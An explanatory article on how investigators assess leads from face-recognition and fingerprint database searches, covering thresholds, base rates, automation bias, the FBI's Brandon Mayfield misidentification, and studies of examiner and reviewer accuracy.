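# Human judgement and machine-generated leads in criminal investigation

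## What a machine-generated lead is and what the analyst adds

A machine-generated lead is a person, a link or an event that software flags for an investigator to examine. Police forces get such leads from fingerprint and face databases, programs that compare unsolved crimes, tools that trace phones or cryptocurrency payments, and, more recently, AI systems that read case files. The analyst is whoever then examines the lead and judges its value, and may be a forensic examiner, a database operator, an intelligence analyst or the detective on the case.

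British police and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an accuracy test. No officer could compare an image with that many photographs by eye, so without the software a force would mostly have to circulate the picture and hope that somebody recognised the face.

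Software does three different jobs. It can narrow a large field, as when a face search reduces those 19 million photographs to a list that one person can look through in an afternoon. It can flag a pattern, such as an odd method of entry shared by three burglaries in neighbouring towns (judging from behaviour, place and time that one offender committed several crimes is known as crime linkage). It can also attribute an act to a named person, as when a tracing program ties a cryptocurrency payment to a particular customer of an exchange. Mistakes matter least in narrowing, provided everybody treats the list only as a set of candidates. A flagged pattern may be a coincidence, and even a real one doesn't identify the offender. An attribution does identify someone, which leaves much less room for error. Many problems start when an investigator reads the output of a narrowing tool as an attribution,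 which is easy to do because the photograph at the top of the list comes with a name.

### One lead, from image to court

The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes a case in which a woman reported that a stranger had tried to attack her after she got off a bus. Police matched CCTV footage of him to a custody photograph taken 14 years earlier and arrested him 48 hours later. He is now serving a life sentence. The case is a fair example of what a face search can do when everything goes right. Someone also has a chance to catch a mistake at every stage between the footage and the verdict.

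The search starts with a probe, the image from the crime that an operator runs against the database. Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards agency, calls the range of pose, lighting, blur and resolution within which an algorithm should work the "capture envelope", and sets out its limits in *Face Recognition* (2026). Outside the envelope, the software may miss the right person. It may also give a stranger a high score, as Grother shows with a face only 32 by 24 pixels in size. An investigator can prevent that by finding a better frame or by not searching. Somebody has to check the probe even when the photographs are good. In the National Physical Laboratory's accuracy test of the algorithm behind the British database, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the testers had to intervene manually on 28 probes whose results looked odd. In some of them, a small second face in the background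 had caused a false recognition.

The software turns the face in the probe image into a numerical template and compares it with the template of every face on file. Each comparison yields a score for how similar the two templates are. The software then sorts the records by score and returns the highest-scoring ones as a candidate list.

Developers of face recognition algorithms use their own scales, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two photographs show the same man. For two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, Grother lists a score of 6803.72 from one recent algorithm and 0.4118 from another, and both are strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 gave the pair 0.562, which was a failed match on its scale.

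Whoever runs the system can also set a threshold, a minimum score that a candidate must reach to be returned. Grother's worked example has eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. With no threshold, the analyst reviews all eight. With a threshold of 3.0, the analyst sees only the first, because the second scored 2.998. Excluding the second candidate could cause police to miss the offender or spare an innocent man from scrutiny.

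So the threshold is a human decision too, though someone usually makes it long before the case arises. Raising it misses some offenders, while lowering it produces more false matches, or candidates who are not the person sought. According to police documents that Wilding and Boffey made public in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the share of searches that returned any potential match fell from 56% to 14% when British police chiefs raised the threshold on the national database. Those percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct.

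The analyst then compares the probe with each candidate and may correctly conclude that none of them is the person sought. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* recorded that only one of the nine face searches Detroit police ran in one year produced an investigative lead. In Britain, a trained operator makes this comparison and an investigating officer then repeats it. A World Economic Forum framework, which the face-recognition vendor IDEMIA (2025) reproduces, adds further checks. If the first examiner finds a possible match, two others review it blind, and the lead goes to the investigators only if all three agree. If the first examiner finds no match, another expert runs the search again. Blind review matters because a reviewer who knows the first examiner's answer is partly judging that colleague's work instead of just comparing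 the faces.

An officer's check does not always catch a false match. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reported that Thames Valley Police arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition search, even though officers had assessed the images themselves. A close resemblance that produces a false match will also tend to mislead the officer who checks it.

The analyst passes on intelligence, which is a reason to enquire, rather than evidence, which supports an arrest or a conviction. Police rules distinguish clearly between the two. The Home Office describes search results as "not evidential". The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Privacy Policy* (2022) requires staff to attach a notice to every identification stating that the result is only an investigative lead and not a positive identification. The Honolulu Police Department tells its detectives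 that results are "only possible name(s)" and do not amount to probable cause, the standard for an arrest in the United States.

A printed caveat seems to be a weak safeguard on its own. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that, in a Home Office survey of 779 users of the British database, roughly a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for identification evidence, which it does not. The ACLU of Maryland, a civil-liberties group, points out that in most of the known wrongful arrests in the United States, police had received such a warning and made the arrest anyway.

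The detective's further enquiries are meant to corroborate the lead or rule it out. Corroboration is evidence for the lead that does not itself depend on it, such as a phone record that puts the candidate near the scene or stolen property in his flat. Enquiries might instead show that he was at work forty miles away, and a detective who checks that before the arrest spares everyone a lot of trouble.

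At the arrest decision, a supervisor or a judge who has to approve a warrant can ask what evidence would remain without the face match. If there is none, the match is still only a lead. The last chance to correct a mistake comes in court, after the person has already been arrested. There the defence can ask who else was on the candidate list, how good the probe image was and what the analyst did with it, but only if they know that there was a search. A 2024 Maryland law requires disclosure to defendants when police acted on a lead from a search, according to the trade publication Police1, which counts a dozen US states with laws setting conditions on police use of the technology.

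### Why a search can return a lookalike

Facial recognition software with no match threshold always ranks somebody first, even if the offender has never had a custody photograph. In that case it sorts millions of strangers by how much they resemble him, and the top candidate may look very much like him. The National Physical Laboratory notes that any candidate such a search returns is a false match.

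A threshold can remove many of these lookalikes, but not all. Identical twins are the extreme case. The laboratory's test happened to include a pair, and although the software never mistook one for the other, their scores against each other fell within the range typical of two photographs of the same person. A threshold would therefore do little to protect an innocent twin if he were the only one on file.

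The size of the database matters as well. Let q be the probability that a single comparison between two different people produces a false match, and let N be the number of people on file. One comparison passes without a false match with probability 1 − q, and all N of them do so with probability (1 − q)^N, if the comparisons are independent. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N.

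The Police National Database holds at least 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. With that figure as N and an invented error rate of 1 in 100 million, the formula gives about 15%. Even at this low error rate, roughly one in seven searches for a person who is not on file would return someone else's record.

The same calculation shows why experience with a phone is a poor guide to a police search. Grother notes that Apple claims a false match rate of about 1 in a million for Face ID. That is low enough when the phone compares one face with its owner's, but at that rate a search of 16.5 million records would return 16 or 17 wrong people on average.

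An investigator with a lead in hand has a slightly different question, namely how likely it is that this lead is right. That depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that the offender is in the database at all. Let h be the chance that the search returns him if he is there, and f the chance that it returns someone else if he is not. Then the share of leads that are right is about

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f).

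The numerator counts searches that find the offender. The second term below the line counts searches that find a stranger because the offender is not on file. (The formula leaves out the rarer case in which the offender is on file and the software returns only somebody else, so it flatters the system a little.)

With invented values of h = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and an even chance that the offender is on file (p = 0.5), 75% of leads are right. If p drops to 0.2, the figure falls to 43%. The software and the quality of the photograph are the same in both cases. The only difference is p, the base rate, which is how likely the offender is to be on file before anybody looks at the software's output. Police are less likely to know p than any of the other numbers. It is probably high for types of crime that mostly involve people with earlier arrests, and low where first offenders or visitors from abroad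 are common.

The laboratory measured real counterparts of h and f, which are used in the formula in the table. The last two columns are calculated from the laboratory's figures and the two invented values of p.

| Threshold | Offender returned if on file (h) | Someone else returned if he is not (f) | Leads that are right, p = 0.5 | Leads that are right, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 75% | 43% |
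| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 88% | 66% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 97% | 90% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 looks worthwhile here, since it lowers h by less than one point and removes more than 90% of the false matches. At 0.90 the testers saw no false matches, but the software missed about 8% of the people who were on file.

These figures should not be applied to a live police search, because the test photographs were generally good and the test database held about 180,000 images, roughly a hundredth of the national one. If every comparison carried the same small risk, a threshold that produces a false match in 2.7% of searches at that size would do so in more than 90% of searches of a database a hundred times larger. The true figure is probably lower, because false matches cluster on certain kinds of face, but a larger database will still contain more lookalikes.

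Suppose the analyst accepts the right candidate 90% of the time and a lookalike 30% of the time (these numbers are also invented). In the unfavourable case above, with p = 0.2, the analyst's review raises the share of leads that are right from 43% to 69%, but nearly a third still point to the wrong person.

Corroboration can raise the probability more. If the candidate's phone was near the scene, and this is ten times as likely for the offender as for an innocent lookalike, the 69% rises to about 96%. Suppose instead that a witness picks the same man out of a set of photographs. The software chose him because he looks like the offender, so a witness might well pick him whether or not he is guilty. If the pick is about as likely in both cases, the figure hardly moves from 69%, even though the file now appears to hold two separate identifications.

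### Trusting the output too much or too little

All of this assumes the analyst judges the candidate on its merits. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, or not looking for evidence against it. An analyst with this bias accepts a weak likeness because the system ranked it first.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes, wherever the belief came from. For example, a detective who has settled on a suspect might assume the suspect is lying about his alibi and not request the footage that could confirm it. Confirmation bias can follow automation bias in the same case, as when an analyst accepts a name because the machine produced it and a detective then interprets all the other evidence to fit that name.

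The opposite error is under-reliance, which means dismissing correct output. Psychologists often speak of algorithm aversion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research which found that people grow more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than humans overall.

To measure automation bias and under-reliance, researchers compare people's decisions with and without the machine's answer, separately for cases where the machine is right and cases where it is wrong. They need to separate these cases because people who simply agree with a system that is usually right will score well on average, even though they do badly on the few cases where their judgement was the only protection against its errors.

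Without seeing the software's answer, the invented analyst accepts 90% of true matches and 30% of lookalikes. Suppose an experimenter shows the analyst the same pairs with the software's verdict attached, and the analyst now accepts 95% of true matches and 60% of lookalikes. The extra 30 points on lookalikes are automation bias. In the p = 0.2 example, they lower the share of correct leads from 69% to 54%, which removes most of the improvement the analyst had made.

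A different analyst distrusts the system and accepts only half of the true matches and 15% of the lookalikes. Of the leads this analyst passes on, 71% are right, slightly better than the 69% of the analyst who judged on the merits. But this analyst also rejects half of the offenders the software found. A count of wrongful arrests would not detect this under-reliance, because a rejected lead does not produce an arrest.

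Researchers test for confirmation bias with a different design. They give two groups the same material but vary what each group believes beforehand, for example by telling only one of them that the suspect has confessed. If the groups then interpret the same fingerprint or alibi differently, the prior belief caused the difference. Researchers can also record what further evidence people ask for and whether any of it could have proved them wrong.

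In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people recruited online in the United States checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong, so they could count undercorrection (letting an error stand) separately from overcorrection (changing a correct answer). Participants were more likely to let errors stand when they had to supply the correct figure for any error they flagged. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

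These people worked with emissions tables rather than custody photographs, and none had police training, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about detectives. Experimenters have found, however, that a machine's answer also sways people who compare faces. The finding about effort seems more likely to transfer, because it concerns ordinary reluctance to do extra work. In a police office, its effect would depend on which answer makes more work for the analyst. If rejecting a candidate requires a written justification and accepting one takes a click, the procedure encourages acceptance.

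## Fingerprint database searches and the Madrid bombing error

Police searched fingerprint files by computer long before they searched faces that way, and fingerprint examiners also have to deal with lookalikes near the top of the list. In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because its examiners had wrongly matched his fingerprint to one on a bag of detonators from the Madrid train bombings. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General interviewed about 70 people to find out what had gone wrong. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reports its findings and describes in detail how a fingerprint search works.

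### From ridges to a ranked list

The probe in a fingerprint search is usually a latent print, an impression left by accident that is often smudged or incomplete. Police compare it with stored prints using an automated fingerprint identification system, or AFIS. In 2004, the FBI's system, IAFIS, held the prints of more than 47 million people.

The examiner first encodes the latent print by marking the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and the direction of the ridges there. The program then searches for prints on file whose points form a similar pattern. It gives a lot of weight to the number of ridges between one point and the next. It ignores some features that a human examiner uses, such as the path of a ridge between two points, and IAFIS did not distinguish a ridge ending from a split.

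Human judgement therefore affects the result before the search begins. FBI examiners told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they had learned from experience which points tend to bring up the right person, and that they left out areas where they could not count the ridges reliably. As with faces, somebody has to decide whether a print is good enough to search. NIST researcher Tabassi points out in Lab Manager's *Automated Fingerprint Analysis Is One Step Closer to Reality* that rejecting a usable print can let the offender go free.

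IAFIS returned 10 or 20 candidates with similarity scores, and the examiner compared each with the latent print by eye. The examiner could identify a candidate as the source, exclude him or call the comparison inconclusive. A second examiner then had to verify any identification. Under the "one discrepancy rule", a single difference that examiners cannot explain rules out an identification.

The ranking seems to have worked well. When a search led to an identification, the person identified had the highest score more than 80% of the time and was among the top three more than 90% of the time. These figures treat the examiners' identifications as correct, so an examiner who favoured candidates at the top of the list would make the ranking look better than it was. The laboratory had declared only about 1,200 identifications since 1999, a small fraction of the searches it ran.

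### The wrong man for the Madrid print

The bombs in Madrid killed about 200 people on 11 March 2004. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the train stations and sent images of fingerprints from the bag abroad through Interpol. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, an FBI supervisor, Terry Green, encoded one of the prints and searched for a match. He thought the fourth candidate on a list of 20 was a match. His unit chief, Michael Wieners, compared the two images side by side and agreed that the match looked good. Green then stopped comparing the other candidates, as was usual at the laboratory.

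The list showed no names, so Green learned only afterwards that the print belonged to Mayfield, whose prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who was working on contract, verified the identification on 19 March. Under the laboratory's procedure, he knew that a colleague had already made it.

The upper left part of the latent print did not match Mayfield's finger. Green decided that this part came from a separate touch, and Wieners accepted this, though he later said that the area had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. One gave up because the comparison was too difficult for the time he had. The other did not believe in a separate touch but, as far as he could remember, at most mentioned his concerns in passing.

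The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. Agents learned that he was a Muslim, that his wife was an immigrant from Egypt, and that he had once represented, in a child custody dispute, a man later convicted of a terrorism offence. They found nothing that connected him with the attacks and no record that he had travelled, and his passport had expired. By mid-April agents were leaning towards the theory that he had touched the bag in the United States and that someone else had taken it to Spain. One of the lead agents said that if he was guilty, he was "one cool customer". The agents were looking for ways to explain the lack of corroboration, when they could have treated it as a reason to doubt the match.

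On 13 April, the Spanish police reported a negative result for Mayfield's prints. Two days later the FBI laboratory told the bureau's counterterrorism staff that it was "absolutely confident" in the identification, without having asked the Spanish examiners why they disagreed. Wieners then went to Madrid to explain the identification. He left expecting the Spanish to change their minds, but Spanish officials later denied that any of them had agreed with him. Three Spanish teams re-examined the prints and found seven points that seemed to match Mayfield and several differences they could not reconcile.

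In early May reporters began asking about an American suspect, and the FBI feared that Mayfield would flee. It arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, a status that allows a court to detain someone whose testimony it needs. Officials accepted that they did not have enough evidence to charge him. In its affidavit, the FBI told the judge that the fingerprint was a "100% identification".

The judge ordered an outside examination, and Mayfield's lawyers chose Kenneth Moses, a former San Francisco police examiner, from names recommended by the FBI laboratory. On 19 May Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. That day the Spanish police told the FBI that it came from Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose fingerprints they held because of an immigration offence. They had also matched his thumb to a second print on the bag. Documents in his name had turned up in the flat where several bombing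 suspects had blown themselves up, while the FBI had never found similar corroboration for Mayfield.

The court released Mayfield the next day, after he had spent 14 days in custody, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May and formally apologised to him and his family.

### Why four examiners agreed

Green had charted 15 points that the latent print and Mayfield's finger seemed to share. The DOJ's *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found that ten of these points also fitted Daoud's print, with similar positions and the same number of ridges between them. Earlier reports of similar prints from different people had shown no more than eight or nine shared points. Moses said that he had never seen or read of two people sharing eight.

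An examiner who compares a latent print with the prints of a suspect from an ordinary inquiry would hardly ever see such a close resemblance. The Inspector General wrote that a database search, by contrast, "is designed to find those prints most likely to confuse an examiner". IAFIS held about 470 million individual prints. If one finger in 100 million resembled the latent print this closely (an invented figure), the database would contain four or five such fingers even without those of the true source, Daoud, who was not on file. There was little reason to expect that a bomber in Madrid would have an American arrest record, and this low base rate meant that any match deserved extra suspicion.

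Ken Smith, a postal inspection examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications, recalled 25 to 30 of them and said that all but one had started with a computer search. His account fits the explanation, but it does not establish that searches have a higher error rate, because he gave no figure for the correct identifications that started the same way.

The resemblance alone would not have been enough, because the prints differed visibly. The examiners also reasoned backwards, using Mayfield's clear print to decide what the blurred one contained. The evidence for this is unusually good, because Green had encoded seven points for the search before he saw Mayfield's print. After seeing it, he changed the type or position of five of them so that they fitted Mayfield's print better. Comparison with Daoud's finger later showed that Green had been right the first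 time about four of those five.

Another five of the 15 points on Green's chart did not exist on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General's consultants thought the latent print by itself gave little or no support for these points. Green said he normally disregarded his own encoding when he compared two prints, so he never had to ask why his first reading had been wrong.

The FBI examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores and dots between the ridges. Wieners found one pair of dots "very persuasive". The dots were visible in Mayfield's rolled fingerprint from his army service but not in a flat impression of the same finger taken the same day. Elsewhere, the examiners apparently dismissed mismatched details as distortion. Some European countries require a minimum number of matching points, but a 12-point rule might not have prevented the error, because the FBI believed it had 15.

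Some outside experts who reviewed the error for the FBI blamed it on too much trust in the computer. The Inspector General disagreed, mainly because Green had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match, and because the system gave him a list rather than a single name. This seems right as far as it goes, since Green did not simply accept the top candidate, but the software influenced him by choosing the 20 people, out of millions, whom he would look at.

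The Inspector General's report is less convincing on verification. It found too little evidence that knowing Green's answer had influenced Massey, partly because Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to contradict, reached the same conclusion. But Moses knew what the FBI had decided, and he later described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His opinion is therefore weak evidence of what an examiner without that knowledge would have concluded. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review. He also said that he had not had to settle any disputes between examiners and verifiers since 2001, while his unit made thousands of identifications. Careful work by the first examiners could explain some of that, but it may also mean that verifiers seldom objected.

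Mayfield's religion played no part in the original match, because the laboratory did not know it. By the time the Spanish objected, however, the examiners had heard about his religion and his former client. Wieners conceded that if the man had been somebody like the "Maytag Repairman", a character from American advertising, they might have reconsidered the match more sceptically and caught the mistake. The Inspector General concluded that this knowledge probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, although the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's confidence in itself mattered more.

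### How the order of a list affects examiners

One case cannot show how often a candidate list misleads people. Dror and Wertheim, in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested this on 23 working examiners by adding altered lists to their normal casework. Together, the examiners received 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each, or 55,200 comparisons. Some lists included the matching print, and the researchers varied its position, so a print the software would normally have ranked first could appear near the bottom.

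Examiners were more likely to miss the right print when it was low on the list, either by excluding it or by calling the comparison inconclusive. They also spent less time on low-ranked candidates. False identifications were more common near the top, and examiners sometimes made them even when the right print was further down.

These results are more persuasive than those of a classroom exercise because they come from real casework. But there were only 23 examiners, so even thousands of comparisons are weak evidence of how examiners elsewhere behave. It is reasonable to expect the top candidate to be right, since it usually is, but it is a mistake to treat the rank as additional evidence. The software calculates the rank from ridge points that the examiner can already see, so a high rank largely reflects the same resemblance the examiner sees.

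### How often examiners make mistakes

Before the Mayfield case, many fingerprint examiners claimed absolute certainty and a zero error rate, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Researchers have since tested such claims with "black box" studies, which measure whether examiners' answers are right without examining how they reached them. The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, says a 2011 FBI study has had a lasting influence on the courts. In that study, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They wrongly matched about 0.1% of the pairs from different people and wrongly ruled out a match for about 7.5% of the pairs from the same person.

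Databases have grown since then, so Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, took their pairs from searches of the FBI's current system, Next Generation Identification. They assigned 100 pairs to each of 156 practising examiners, with 20 pairs from the same source and 80 from different sources. The examiners gave these answers:

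| Examiner's answer | Prints from the same source | Prints from different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Examiners made a false identification in about two of every thousand comparisons between different people, and one participant was responsible for most of them. The researchers found no sign that the newer system had raised the rate. Missed identifications were far more common. Examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of same-source pairs, and they left about another third undecided or judged the latent print useless. Some of the answers in that third were probably sensible, because a poor print may not support any conclusion.

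Examiners of palm prints also make wrong exclusions at a higher rate than false identifications. In a study of 226 examiners, summarised in the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022*, the false-identification rate was 0.7% and the wrong-exclusion rate was 9.5%. The review concludes that examiners set their standards to avoid naming the wrong person, even though this means excluding the right one more often.

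As in a face search, the risk grows with the number of comparisons. If the person who left the print is not on file and the examiner compares 20 wrong candidates, with a 0.2% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one false identification is about 4%. This figure is rough because candidates low on a list should be easier to exclude and one unusual participant made most of the false identifications.

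The studies may also underestimate how often examiners make mistakes. People who know they are being tested may take more care than they would on a busy day. Some answers are also missing. Hicklin and colleagues analysed 14,224 answers, but 156 examiners with 100 pairs each should have given 15,600. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* deals with missing answers. If examiners tend to skip difficult pairs, the measured error rate will be too low.

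Courts have not settled whether fingerprint evidence is reliable either. Criminal Legal News reports that the New Jersey Supreme Court has ordered a full hearing on the question.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy for backward reasoning, which the Inspector General recommended, is to make examiners record what they see in the latent print before they look at any candidate. Examiners could still change their minds later, but the change would be on record and they could be asked to justify it. Green's encoding happened to provide such a record, but nobody used it that way until after the error came to light.

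Some experimental evidence supports the idea. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether latent prints, some shown alone and others next to a known print, were good enough to compare. Examiners were more likely to call a latent print suitable when a print from a different person was beside it, even if the latent print was very poor. Seeing a candidate therefore changes how examiners judge the latent print. The experiment did not measure whether recording features first leads to fewer false identifications.

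Shuffling the candidate list would stop examiners from giving the first few candidates most of their attention. The altered lists in Dror and Wertheim's study show why this might help, but shuffling would also make examiners compare more prints. If the right print is on a shuffled list of 20 and the examiner stops at the first match, he will look at an average of 10.5 candidates to find it, whereas the software would usually have ranked it first. The extra comparisons might tire examiners, who could then miss more matches or make errors anywhere on the list instead of mainly at the top.

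Shuffling the list also does little if the scores are still shown, since examiners can use them to work out the original order. But hiding the scores would remove a useful clue, as FBI examiners told the Inspector General that a large gap between the first candidate's score and the rest suggests that the first is the source. A laboratory could reveal the scores after the examiner has recorded a decision. Most of the evidence for hiding scores is about list order, and neither shuffling the list nor hiding the scores would have done much to prevent the Mayfield error, because he was only fourth on the list and his print really was similar.

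Blind verification by a second examiner has better support. When Hicklin and colleagues gave the same pairs to several examiners, no two examiners made the same false identification, so an independent check would have exposed all of them. Examiners repeated only 15% of the wrong exclusions, so a second opinion would also recover many missed identifications if laboratories would pay to check exclusions as well.

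However, there were few false identifications to repeat, and most came from one person who may have been careless or unskilled. A second examiner easily catches that kind of error. If two examiners each had an independent 0.2% chance of making a false identification, they would both make the same one about four times in a million. But a very close lookalike print can mislead both examiners for the same reason, so the risk in a case like Mayfield's must be much higher.

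Blind verification is also hard to arrange. If a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the second examiner can guess the first examiner's conclusion from the request. To prevent this, the laboratory has to send exclusions and inconclusive comparisons too, which takes more staff time.

After the Mayfield case, the FBI reviewed earlier identifications that depended on a single latent print from an IAFIS search. According to slides on NIST's website, it found none that were false. That is reassuring, but such a review can only find errors that the reviewer recognises, and experienced examiners had also checked the Madrid print and missed the error.

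## Experiments on people checking a face-matching algorithm

In both fingerprint and face searches, the analyst has to reject the lookalikes that the software picks out. How well people do this with faces depends partly on the task. In one-to-one matching, they decide whether two photographs show the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. In list review, they look through the candidates from a search, as police do when they search a custody database, and may have to conclude that none is right. Most of the experiments below on how an algorithm's answer sways people used one-to-one matching, so their results may not carry over fully to police work.

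### How accurate the software is

In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) cite NIST's published tests as evidence that many leading algorithms are more than 99.9% accurate on standard sets of high-quality images. They were writing about one-to-one matching, not searches of a large database.

In a NIST test from 2014, algorithms searched 1.6 million police photographs, and the right person was among the top ten candidates for 80% to 97% of the people sought, depending on the algorithm. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) report these scores in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. The software has improved since then, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but they help in interpreting that study because it used an algorithm of the same generation.

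Many police images fall short of that quality. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) points out that probe images from real investigations are often blurry or dark, or show only part of a face. Accuracy also falls when several years separate the two photographs. Researchers have reported racial bias in some algorithms, and a human check may not remove it, since people tend to be worse at matching faces of another race than their own.

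A common argument for keeping a person in the process is that even a very accurate algorithm sometimes makes a mistake that anyone could see. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested whether people correct such mistakes. Their results are easier to interpret when compared with how well people match faces without help.

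### How well people match strangers' faces

People are very good at matching faces they know and much worse at matching strangers' faces. On standard one-to-one tests with unfamiliar faces, the average person gets 10% to 30% of the pairs wrong, according to Carragher and colleagues.

Professional experience does not necessarily make people better at matching faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with the people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and in a second test they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had served or how much training they had.

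Reviewing a list of faces is even harder. For the 2015 study, commercial software searched a database of more than a million Australian passport holders for the faces most similar to each applicant's. Participants saw the applicant's photograph above a list of eight faces and had 18 seconds to pick him out or say that he was not there. Half of the lists contained an earlier photograph of the applicant, often taken many years before. The researchers shuffled the faces so that participants could not use their order as a clue.

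Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, got 69.1% of the lists right. Twenty-four passport reviewers, who used the same software in their daily work but had little training, got 48.1% right. Untrained students and members of the public got 47.6%. The gap between the examiners and the reviewers was a little over one standard deviation, which psychologists count as large, although seven examiners are too few to measure it precisely.

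Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, higher than both the reviewers and the untrained group. The examiners overlooked the right face about as often as everyone else, but they did better because they were less likely to pick a wrong one, which is the more important skill when the result may be an arrest. Individual scores among all the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, again with no relation to years in the job.

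These results were much worse than those psychologists had found in earlier tests, in which people made errors on about 30% of ten-face line-ups. The photographs in those tests were taken only minutes apart, which made the right face easier to recognise. But ageing cannot explain why people did so badly on lists that did not include the applicant. White and colleagues suggest that the software had found better lookalikes than a researcher could find by hand in a small collection.

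Another result fits this explanation. Overall accuracy was slightly higher for non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than for Caucasian ones (48.1%), although people usually do worse with faces from another ethnic group. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had many more potential lookalikes for a Caucasian applicant. The researchers had not planned this comparison and are cautious about the cause.

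Reviewers' errors can limit how often the whole search succeeds. Carragher and Hancock note that participants in the 2015 study picked out the right face on only 45% of the lists that included it. If the software puts the right person on the list 90% of the time, and the reviewer finds him on 45% of those lists, the search succeeds in about 40% of cases. Perfect software would raise that only to 45%, assuming the reviewer's accuracy stayed the same.

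Police work is easier than this test in some ways and harder in others. A detective on a serious case can look for longer than 18 seconds, and examiners seem to gain most from extra time. But most CCTV images are much worse than passport photographs. The applicant was also on half of the lists, whereas real passport fraud is rare, and other experiments suggest that people are more likely to miss a target when targets seldom appear.

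Longer candidate lists also cause more errors. Carragher and Hancock report that this was true of both novices and professional reviewers in a 2018 experiment by Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson. A long list made some sense when algorithms often ranked the right person seventh or eighth. If a newer algorithm nearly always ranks that person first, the extra candidates barely improve the chance of finding him and give reviewers more opportunities to pick a stranger. Police might still want a longer list when the probe image is poor, because the ranking is then less reliable, but that is also when reviewers find it hardest to tell the candidates apart.

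### Examiners and super-recognisers

Some people are much better than average at comparing faces. Forensic facial examiners have long training and usually take their time over comparisons, which are often meant for use in court. Super-recognisers rely on natural talent, and London's Metropolitan Police has used them as specialists, according to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018).

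The best-known comparison is *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018). On a difficult test, examiners, super-recognisers and professional reviewers were all more accurate than students. They were also more accurate than fingerprint examiners, who compare patterns for a living but not faces, so general forensic experience does not seem to be enough. Individual scores varied widely. Combining a person's judgement with an algorithm's could give better results than either alone.

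Agencies choose and train their reviewers differently, which may explain why reviewers did well here but no better than students in the passport study. A police force therefore can't infer much about its own reviewers' ability from their job title.

*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared 37 police and civilian super-recognisers with forensic examiners and laboratories in 14 countries and with ten neural networks. It found similarly high accuracy in all of them, but the super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently and tended to answer "same person", while the examiners were slow, favoured neither answer and adjusted their confidence to how difficult each pair of faces was.

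A bias towards answering "same person" would be worrying in a police search, where the list is full of people who look alike. But earlier research cited in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) found that, on hard tests, super-recognisers required more resemblance than other people did before judging two faces to be the same person. The direction of the bias may depend on the test or on how super-recognisers are defined. A force that employs them would benefit from measuring how often they accept lookalikes as well as how many offenders they find.

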